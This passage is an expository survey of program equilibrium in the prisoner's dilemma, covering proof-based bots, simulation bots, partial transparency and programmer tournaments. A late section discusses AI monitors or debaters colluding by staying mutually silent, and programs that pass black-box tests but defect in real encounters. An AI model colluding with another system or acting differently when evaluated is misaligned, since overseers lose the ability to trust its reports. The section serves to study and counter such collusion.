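3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself, so these steps have proved Ψ.
4. There is therefore a proof of Ψ, and by step 2 both programs cooperate.

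Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can also use different axioms, as long as both sets prove everything in a common core that is strong enough for Löb's argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra 2. It cooperates only if it can prove both that

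- the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot
- the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

FairBot earns what Danielson's constrained maximiser earned against the corresponding opponents, and PrudentBot earns what the reciprocal cooperator earned.

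PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues studied a broad class of programs that act on what they can prove about their opponents. They proved that a program in this class cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it considers only how the opponent treats it.

The second test also needs a stronger set of axioms. To prove that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector, one must show that FairBot would find no proof that the defector cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would supply such a proof, since they prove everything. PrudentBot therefore runs this test with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with copies of itself.

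PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but it does worse against TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues include. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with FairBot, which gets 3, but defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1, because PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which some program of this kind would be the best, but ran into several obstacles.

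### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A search that finds nothing might never end, so a real program has to stop searching at some maximum proof length and then choose a move.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In a simple form, Critch's version of Löb's theorem is that

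if ⊢ (for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)), then ⊢ (for every k above some threshold, p(k)).

FairBots satisfy the condition because if either can find a proof within its limit that both cooperate, both cooperate. The theorem therefore implies that they provably cooperate at every limit above the threshold.

That proof must also be short enough for the programs to find. The general statement has a proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular limit mainly requires writing the limit down, which takes seven digits for a limit of one million. The limit soon exceeds the length of the proof as the limit rises.

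Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Roughly, it applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided that both have high enough limits on proof length and raise those limits for opponents with longer code.

Most people wrongly expect both programs to defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had tried the question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. In later presentations to about 100 computer science students and staff, around 95% predicted mutual defection, even after about five minutes of discussion.

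Critch and colleagues gave the limited FairBot a more descriptive name, which Duclaux and colleagues write as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection".

| | Searches for a proof that the opponent will | If it finds one | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | cooperate | cooperates | defects |
| **CupodBot** | defect | defects | cooperates |

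With high limits on proof length, two DupocBots cooperate and get 3 each, while two CupodBots defect and get 1 each, even though CupodBot looks friendlier. CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, while DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Two CupodBots defect because a short enough proof that both will defect would make them both defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

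CupodBot cooperates with almost anyone if its limit on proof length is very low. With a limit of ten characters, it finds no proof of defection even against an unconditional defector, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues warn that two companies or other institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their procedures to each other, the expectation of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions adopt a rule like DupocBot's before becoming transparent, and sketch a document for two such institutions to sign. The document, which is not a contract, records that each has inspected the other and predicts that both will cooperate, and this prediction triggers their cooperation.

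The theorem doesn't show that real institutions would behave this way, because it assumes that the reasoners can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources those chains require, and that the institutions actually follow the rules they disclose.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated. The obvious argument for this is that the two programs are mirror images, so their moves must be opposite. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

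The proof system might not treat the two moves alike. If it represents cooperation by 1 and defection by 0, for example, a statement about cooperation might have a proof of 990 characters while the matching statement about defection needs 1,010. If proofs are limited to 1,000 characters, one program's search would succeed and the other's would fail. That could lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

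Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 for a proof system they specified in full. It consists of Peano arithmetic plus two symbols, one for each move. A further axiom makes one symbol equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, but leaves open which is which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, so swapping the two symbols in any axiom gives an axiom.

1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the symbols for cooperation and defection throughout. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
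2. Exchanging the moves in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and the reverse. It also turns the statement "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", which DupocBot tries to prove, into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which CupodBot tries to prove.
3. The two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. Each program would then have proved something false about the other, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements.
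5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Unlike the results that use Löb's theorem, this one holds at every limit, however low. But it depends on the symmetry of the proof system. For a system that represents the two moves differently, the argument fails at step 1, and the 2022 conjecture remains open.

### Checking the proofs by computer

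Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They believe this is the first such treatment of programs with limited proof searches. It runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. Lean checks the agents' reasoning, but readers still have to check that the ten definitions on which all the results rest describe the intended game.

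About 96,000 of the lines support the single fact that whenever the system has a proof of a statement, it can also prove, at a manageable length, that this proof exists. Critch's version of Löb's theorem depends on this fact, which Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form.

The work also uncovered a mistake in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They said it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but with a high enough limit, it defects against every program. In logic, a conditional statement is true if its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional and make DIMCID defect. Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID does defect, whatever its opponent does.

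Duclaux and colleagues tried to work out the outcome of every pairing among twelve programs, including each program with its own copy. They settled 69 of the 78 pairs. In the other nine, a program needs to prove that some search for a proof will fail. One way to prove that a statement has no proof of up to k characters is to check every candidate, but writing that out would take far more than k characters. Whether a much shorter argument exists is an open question in logic.

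The same question arises for PrudentBot, which was not one of the twelve. Suppose both of its searches have limit k and its opponent is DupocBot. PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot would defect against an unconditional defector, which DupocBot would do only because its own search failed. If that proof fits within k characters, both programs cooperate and get 3; otherwise both defect and get 1. The same is true of two PrudentBots.

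Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited proof searches with the right parameters. Nobody yet knows whether this is true for PrudentBot with a single limit, so its cooperative results in the earlier table are certain only when proofs can be of any length.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program can simulate its opponent without using formal logic. The most naive simulator runs the opponent's program with the simulator's own code as input, then copies the resulting move. This works well against unconditional cooperators and defectors. But if two naive simulators meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move.

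A program can escape the loop by running its opponent against a simpler program, as TitForTatBot does. But the opponent may treat the simpler program differently from the one running the simulation. Duclaux and colleagues' OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. When TitForTatBot runs OBot against an unconditional cooperator, OBot cooperates, so TitForTatBot cooperates too. But OBot defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot doesn't cooperate with unconditional defectors. TitForTatBot gets 0 and OBot gets 5.

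Caspar Oesterheld found a better way out in the 2019 article *Robust Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls the program the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one
    copy the resulting move
```

When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations within simulations. Every program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain to the real game. Both players therefore always cooperate, even if ε is 1%.

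The average length of the chain follows from a short calculation. Let L be the expected number of programs that run, including the one that makes the real move. One program always runs. With probability 1 − ε it starts another, from which point the expected number is again L. So

L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

With ε at 10%, the average chain has ten programs, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50. Only one of the two programs needs the random step. A naive simulator also cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot, though the chain is then about twice as long.

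### How large ε can be

A larger ε saves computing time but makes defection more attractive, because the program sometimes cooperates without checking. Against a player who submits an unconditional defector, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector averages

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

That is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2.

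A player can also submit a program that usually cooperates but defects with some small probability d. The program that the ε-grounded FairBot simulates then makes its own random choice, separately from the one that makes the real move. This has two effects on the player's payoff:

- With probability d, the real program defects. Against a cooperator it earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
- With probability (1 − ε)d, the ε-grounded FairBot runs a simulation that ends in defection and copies it. The player, who is usually cooperating, then gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3.

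For small d, the player loses on balance if 3(1 − ε) is greater than 2, which means that ε must be below 1/3. The player's exact average payoff is

3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, no value of d above zero raises this above 3. If ε is 0.4, an unconditional defector averages only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.017, a small gain that is enough to break the equilibrium.

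Occasional defection is harder to deter because the real defection and the copied one rarely happen together. An unconditional defector usually meets a copied defection and gets 1, while an occasional defector usually defects against a cooperator. In Oesterheld's example, the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, so defecting against a cooperator gains only 1 over mutual cooperation, and ε can be as high as 2/3 and still deter both kinds of deviation.

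These limits cover every program the other player could submit, because any program, however complicated, has some overall probability of cooperating with the ε-grounded FairBot, and only that probability affects the payoffs. This assumes that the program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 5.

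### More players and costly simulation

Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has to run two others. Each of those may run two more, so the number of programs at each level is on average 2(1 − ε) times the number at the level before. If ε is below 1/2, the number of programs tends to grow from level to level, and the simulation may never finish.

If all the programs can read the same list of random numbers, they can stop simulating at the same level, and the process always ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer developed simulation-based programs for games with any number of players and proved a folk theorem for the case with shared random numbers. Without shared random numbers, their programs still support many more outcomes than the ε-grounded FairBot does, but no simulation-based programs can achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

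The models discussed so far let a player run the other's program for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what they will do. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, that information is worthless to a player who cares only about the payoffs, since defecting is the best reply to either move.

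It can help when the simulating player moves first, as one of Hume's farmers does. Suppose Row can cooperate, defect, or pay c to learn whether Column would return cooperation. Column defects if Row does. If Column returns cooperation with probability q, Row averages

- 3q by trusting Column
- 1 by defecting
- 3q + (1 − q) − c by simulating Column and cooperating only if Column would.

Trusting and simulating are equally good for Row when 1 − q = c. Column gets 3 by returning cooperation. If Row simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts, Column gets 5 − 4s by exploiting Row, which equals 3 when s is one half. So when c = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Row simulates half the time and Column returns cooperation 90% of the time. Row averages 2.7 and Column 3, compared with 1 each without simulation.

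The equilibrium exists as long as simulating lowers Row's payoff by no more than 2/3, the same threshold as for inspecting a partner's character in the earlier example. Simulation is worthwhile for Row because Column sometimes exploits cooperation. There is still an equilibrium in which Row never cooperates and Column never returns cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can help both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, but that it leaves both worse off in some other games.

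### Proof or simulation

A proof-based program can cooperate with one that isn't proof-based. Oesterheld shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot. This is again the conditional in Löb's theorem, so the proof exists.

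PrudentBot needs a small change because it can never prove that an ε-grounded FairBot would certainly defect against an unconditional defector. The FairBot cooperates with probability ε even then. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some chosen probability, no higher than 1 − ε, so it also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. All of these programs defect against one that cooperates only with its own copies. These results assume that proof searches have no length limit.

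| | DupocBot with a high limit | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Against a copy of itself | 3 | 3 |
| Against an unconditional defector | 1 | 1 − ε |
| Against an unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Against a program that cooperates with it, but without a short enough proof | 5 | 3 |

The last row shows a difference in robustness. DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand. A simulator only has to run the other program's code, so it can cooperate with programs that are hard to analyse, as long as they finish in reasonable time.

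Simulation also needs less computation than proof search, at least when the search takes its simplest form. Critch and colleagues describe a search that goes through every possible text in alphabetical order. Their program uses 100 characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of just 20 characters. Duclaux and colleagues call such a search impractical, and established their results by proving what the programs would do instead of running them.

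A cleverer search could be much faster. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would both finish in a fraction of a second if they first tried the known proof of their own cooperation. By the same method, a proof-based program could be quicker than a simulator, since it wouldn't have to work through a long chain. But the right proof depends on how the programs are written, so their authors would need a common standard for a fast search, which brings back part of the problem of agreeing on a text. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots with existing proof software, and left open how much the two programs could differ.

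Simulation can also require as much computation as a proof search. An ε-grounded FairBot that simulates DupocBot has to run DupocBot's entire proof search before it can copy the move.

The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly easier to exploit than DupocBot. With ε at 1%, it averages 0.99 against an unconditional defector, which averages 1.04. Lowering ε further reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations in proportion. DupocBot loses nothing to defectors if its proof system is sound and its code has no errors.

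## Agents that see only part of each other's strategy

A program needs the other player's complete code to compare it with its own, prove things about it or simulate it. Most players have less information. A player may notice that the other is about to change plan, get a noisy sign that the other follows the same rule, see a score for how similar their strategies are, or have a belief about which program the other has submitted.

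Partial information can be enough. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and one considers switching to defection. With probability d, the other notices in time and defects too. The switch then earns 1 with probability d and 5 otherwise, for an average of

5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d.

Cooperating earns 3, so cooperation holds when d is at least 1/2. The same arithmetic applies to a check that might expose a substituted program. In general, d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), so a larger temptation requires more visibility.

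The example assumes that the other player was going to cooperate, that this player never raises a false alarm, and that every way of switching is equally visible. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain when any of these assumptions fails.

### A change of plan that shows

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2013) call players translucent if others may detect a switch from one strategy to another. Gauthier's threshold depended instead on how well players read each other's lasting dispositions. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, build on Halpern and Pass's work to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments.

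Capraro and Halpern's player intends to cooperate and has two beliefs. One is the probability β that the other will cooperate if nothing seems amiss. The other is the probability α that the other would notice a switch to defection and defect in response. In the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, cooperating yields βb − c on average and defecting yields (1 − α)βb, so the player cooperates if

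αβb ≥ c.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields 3β and defecting yields 1 + 4(1 − α)β, so the player cooperates if α is at least (1 + β)/(4β). This threshold is 50% for a player who is sure of the other's cooperation and 75% for one who thinks it 50% likely. If β is below one third, the player defects even if detection is certain.

Only the player's beliefs matter here, and they can be wrong. In a typical laboratory experiment, strangers play anonymously over computers, so they cannot detect each other's plans. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where faces and gestures reveal plans. They cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people give more in public goods games and drop less litter, perhaps because the eyes make them feel more translucent.

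The theory also fits some patterns in the experiments. People cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost smaller. In public goods games they cooperate more in larger groups, while in price competition they cooperate less when there are more firms. But the model takes both beliefs as given, so it explains cooperation only to the extent that people hold them.

*Translucent Players* (2016), a later version of the paper, leaves "translucent equilibrium" out of its main argument because the concept assumes a great deal about what players believe about each other's rationality. In a translucent equilibrium, one player can't cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting, whatever the other player noticed.

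### A noisy sign that the other follows the same rule

*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) studies a population whose members receive a sign of whether their opponent uses the same strategy. Players reconsider their strategies one at a time. The player reconsidering usually adopts the most successful strategy already in use, sometimes copies another player at random, and very rarely tries a strategy that may be new to the population.

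New strategies are so rare that everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. Levine and Pesendorfer show that a strategy prevails in the long run if, in a two-way contest with any rival, it earns more than the rival whenever at least half of the population uses it. It can take over after fewer chance imitations than a rival would need to displace it.

If players can perfectly recognise their own strategy in an opponent, the winning strategy in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everyone else. Other strategies can't gain its cooperation by mimicking it.

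Noise makes this harder. Suppose each player independently reads the other correctly with probability p. "Recognisers" cooperate with players who seem to share their strategy and defect against everyone else. They average 1 + 3p − p² against each other and p against unconditional defectors. Defectors average 5 − 4p against recognisers and 1 against each other. When each group makes up half the population, recognisers earn more if p is above about 68%. They then also beat the other possible rules and prevail in the long run, whereas unconditional defection prevails if p is lower.

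The required accuracy is higher than the one half in the first example, partly because of false alarms. Even when everyone else is a recogniser, defecting is unprofitable only if p exceeds about 63%. Even after the recognisers have won, false alarms reduce their average payoff from 3 to 2.61 at 70% accuracy, because they defect on players who follow the same rule but happen to look different.

Outcomes can be worse if players can also harm each other. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, players can give a gift, do nothing or attack, and at intermediate accuracy they attack those who look different but never give gifts. Suppose a gift costs the giver 2 and is worth 3 to the recipient, while an attack costs the attacker 1 and the victim 3. The long-run strategy includes attacks once accuracy passes 67%, but gifts only once it passes 83%. At 75%, players average −1, whereas they would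 get 0 by doing nothing.

*The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007) concludes that more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes. In the example with gifts and attacks, this is true except at the point where attacks begin.

These results depend on nobody being able to pass for a recogniser. When Levine and Pesendorfer add a strategy that can imitate any other, cooperation disappears from the long-run outcome.

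### A single similarity score

The sign in that model concerns whether two strategies are the same. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let players observe a single number that measures how different their strategies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or agents might see that their strategies came from the same code base.

In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold, then observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error. The error is drawn separately for each player and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if the observed value is no greater than their own threshold. If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

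Suppose both thresholds are 1 and Row lowers its own by a small amount x. Row now defects with probability 2x, because its threshold falls by x and the observed difference rises by x. Column, whose threshold is unchanged, defects with probability x. In the example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the temptation payoff is 4. Row gains 1 when it defects and loses 3 when Column defects, so its expected net loss is 3x − 2x = x. Two thresholds of 1 therefore form an equilibrium.

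With a temptation payoff of 5, Row gains about 4x by defecting more and still loses only about 3x, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Partial cooperation still is, because both players can submit any equal threshold up to 2/3. At 2/3, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and averages 2.56. Equal thresholds of zero or less, which lead to mutual defection, are an equilibrium at either temptation payoff.

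With a suitable measure of difference, a score can support every outcome that gives each player more than the punishment payoff, much as full access to the other's code can. The proof uses a measure that returns 0 for the intended pair of strategies and 1 for any other partner, which amounts to the copy test with the comparison built into the measure.

More natural measures of similarity allow fewer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats the players alike, two copies of a strategy count as at least as similar as any other pair, and large differences carry no further information. A player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's strategy instead, which would rule out the unequal outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The result covers games in which defecting brings the same gain whatever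 the other player does. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4 but not 5.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops another equilibrium concept based on similarity. An agent considering a switch takes it as evidence that similar agents will switch too. If b is the probability that the other agent makes the same switch, defecting from mutual cooperation earns 5 − 4b, so cooperation again requires b to be at least 1/2. With no similarity, the equilibria are the usual Nash equilibria, while exact copies choose whatever is best if they all do it.

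The formula matches the first example, but nothing here causes the other player to respond. This raises the old objection that Row's choice may be evidence about Column's without influencing it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing the people who submit the strategies, whose choices do change the score.

### Neural networks that learn from the score

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the game harder by replacing each move with a function that converts one set of numbers into another. One function counted as full cooperation and another as full defection, and a player could choose anything in between. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each network received a noisy measure of the average distance between the two networks' outputs.

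The networks took turns learning, each improving its payoff against the other's current strategy. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents is a good reply to a network that already does so, but defecting is the best reply to any other network, so neither network gains by adopting the cooperative strategy first.

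In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. All of the networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as it grew. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

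The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Because pretraining had already given them the pattern that an equilibrium needs, the experiment shows that cooperation can partly survive further learning, but not that it arises without such pretraining. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may prepare a network poorly for a trained opponent that defects.

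### Changes that the other cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial transparency with a "transparency map", which assigns a belief to each program that Column might submit. The belief is a list of possible programs and their probabilities, and Row's program uses it to choose a move. The game is an open-source game if the map always identifies Column's program, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the belief is the same whatever Column submits.

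Between these extremes, the amount of information matters less than whether it reveals behaviour. For example, learning which company wrote Row's program doesn't help Column if that company could have written either a cooperative program or a defecting one.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can change what a program does without changing what the opponent observes. More exactly, for any program, any belief it might receive and any move, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move on that belief. If this is true of both players, the pure equilibria, in which each player submits one definite program, yield only the original game's pure equilibrium outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proof runs as follows:

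1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and Row's program cooperates.
2. Another program looks the same to Column but defects on the belief that Row's program receives.
3. Row submits that program instead. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Row's payoff rises by 2 if Column cooperates and by 1 if Column defects. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

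The same argument applies to Column, which leaves only mutual defection. Two unconditional defectors are in equilibrium under any transparency map.

In a black-box test, Column can't read Row's code but can give the program test inputs and observe its moves. If those inputs differ recognisably from the ones in the real encounter, Row can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real encounter. Passing more tests of the same kind would not show that the program will cooperate when the two actually play. Duclaux and colleagues compare this with the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

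A noisy test is therefore different from a test with a known gap. If Column's tests have an even chance of covering the situation in which the players will meet, Column detects a defection there half the time, which is just enough in the first example. But d is zero if the tests always leave that situation out, however many others they cover.

### How much transparency eight programs need

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how cooperation depends on transparency in a library of eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, TitForTatBot, OBot, CupodBot and DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so defecting against a cooperator gained only 1, and d in the first example would need to be only one third.

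With full transparency, the library had three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperated, and in another both always defected. The third group was a single equilibrium in which both cooperated 61% of the time. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gave DupocBot a probability of at least one ninth. The researchers ran the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations. All of them ended in full cooperation, and in 955 of them DupocBot survived alongside TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator.

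Adding two programs to the library, one that defected only on DupocBot and one that defected only on CupodBot, slightly reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation, to 97.5%.

Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency by giving each program a belief concentrated on programs similar to its actual opponent. They built one set of beliefs from similarity in behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs made different moves, and another from similarity in the structure of the programs' code. A program cooperated if its belief gave a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with. They call α the program's caution, and gave all eight programs the same value.

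They defined the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 48%, for instance, a program that began with eight equally likely opponents is left about as uncertain as if it had three equally likely ones. They tested levels from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

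| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 47%, but at 48% full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The same happened at the other thresholds, although mutual defection always remained an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where behavioural beliefs led to endless cycles in which both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

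More cautious programs needed more transparency because they required stronger evidence before cooperating, while less cautious ones risked cooperating with a defector. DupocBot is safe from exploitation when it knows its opponent's code, but a version that acts on beliefs about its opponent can mistake a defector for a cooperator.

These thresholds would change with a different library of programs. Players also based their beliefs on a fixed measure of similarity, without considering how common each program had become. A player who knew that defectors had nearly died out would have reason to be less suspicious.

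Some results also depend on the unsolved question about short proofs from the previous section. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot would not find the proofs it needed to cooperate with two of the other programs. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation with full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. At higher levels of caution, full cooperation was possible over some ranges of low transparency, impossible when transparency was somewhat higher, and possible again near full transparency. More transparency therefore doesn't always make cooperation easier, even in this small library.

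### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation is the better outcome for the two players, but not necessarily for anyone else. The prosecutor in Tucker's story wants each robber to inform on the other, and neither does if they cooperate. Drivers pay more when two petrol stations cooperate by keeping their prices high.

Anyone who relies on two agents to check each other is in the prosecutor's position. The agents face a prisoner's dilemma if each gains by reporting the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. Reporting is then defection. If the agents cooperate, neither reports anything, and the person relying on them can't easily tell whether there was anything to report.

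Duclaux and colleagues study transparency mainly because it could undermine some methods for keeping AI systems safe. These methods have one system oversee another, or have two systems challenge each other's claims in a debate, and they could fail if the systems learned enough about each other to collude. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on large language models, though they tested only small programs.

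The first example suggests two ways to discourage collusion. An overseer could increase the reward for reporting. If reporting a silent partner earned 9 instead of 5, the agents would stay silent only if each had at least a 75% chance of noticing the other's plan to report, instead of 50%. The overseer could also limit what the agents can learn about each other. It could inspect both programs without letting either inspect the other, and avoid using two copies of the same program, since any sensible similarity score would give them the highest possible rating.

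Secret reports would help for the same reason. If each agent can report without changing anything the other observes beforehand, the theorem on undetectable deviations rules out mutual silence as a pure equilibrium. This protection covers only a single encounter, since agents that meet repeatedly could still punish a report if they later found out about it.

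## Learning agents and language models that read each other's code

The theorems about visible programs show that cooperation is stable once both players have submitted suitable programs, but they do not establish whether real players would submit such programs. A player may read the opponent's code correctly and still write a program that others can exploit. Even two players who read and write code well may settle on mutual defection.

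### Two tournaments among programmers

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held an open tournament for programs that receive each other's source code. Each entry played one round against every other entry and had ten seconds to choose a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if that program had defected. The organiser hoped this rule would remove any reason to stall or to make an opponent fail.

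The forum post *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* reports that 21 people or teams entered, and that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points. Mutual defection in every round would have earned 20.

Luck strongly affected the scores because each pairing played only one round. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. Programs by entrants called Quinn and selbram now led with 37.1 and 36.2 points. Sy's program dropped to third with 35.0, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

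Quinn's and Selbram's programs both examined their opponents but almost never cooperated. Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that ran it twice to predict its move would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. Selbram's program ran its opponent and copied the resulting move, but only if the opponent passed a check that it could reproduce its own code properly. It never cooperated in the original tournament. Selbram had expected many more programs that copy a simulated move, and much more mutual cooperation.

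The entries that tried to read code often did it badly. One reader looked at the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would also have cooperated with an unconditional defector. The program that came last searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "eval", and cooperated with an unconditional defector because its text contained none of those words. One entrant noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with an unconditional defector and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

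A second tournament, in 2014, used 100-round matches with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Programs could simulate their opponents but not read their code. The lower-scoring half dropped out after each stage, and the organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times with the same eleven programs. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. Two of them, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, shared first place overall. All three simulated their opponents to see whether they would punish a defection, and cooperated if they would.

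Tit-for-tat can sustain most of this cooperation without simulating its opponent. Its weak point in a match of known length is the last round, when it can no longer punish a defection. One participant described a program that addresses this weakness. It defects forever after any defection, and in round 98 it simulates its opponent to check whether the opponent would defect in round 99 or 100. If so, the program defects first. The opponent then gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating to the end.

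Simulation was useful for only a small part of each match. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well.

### What a learner would have to find

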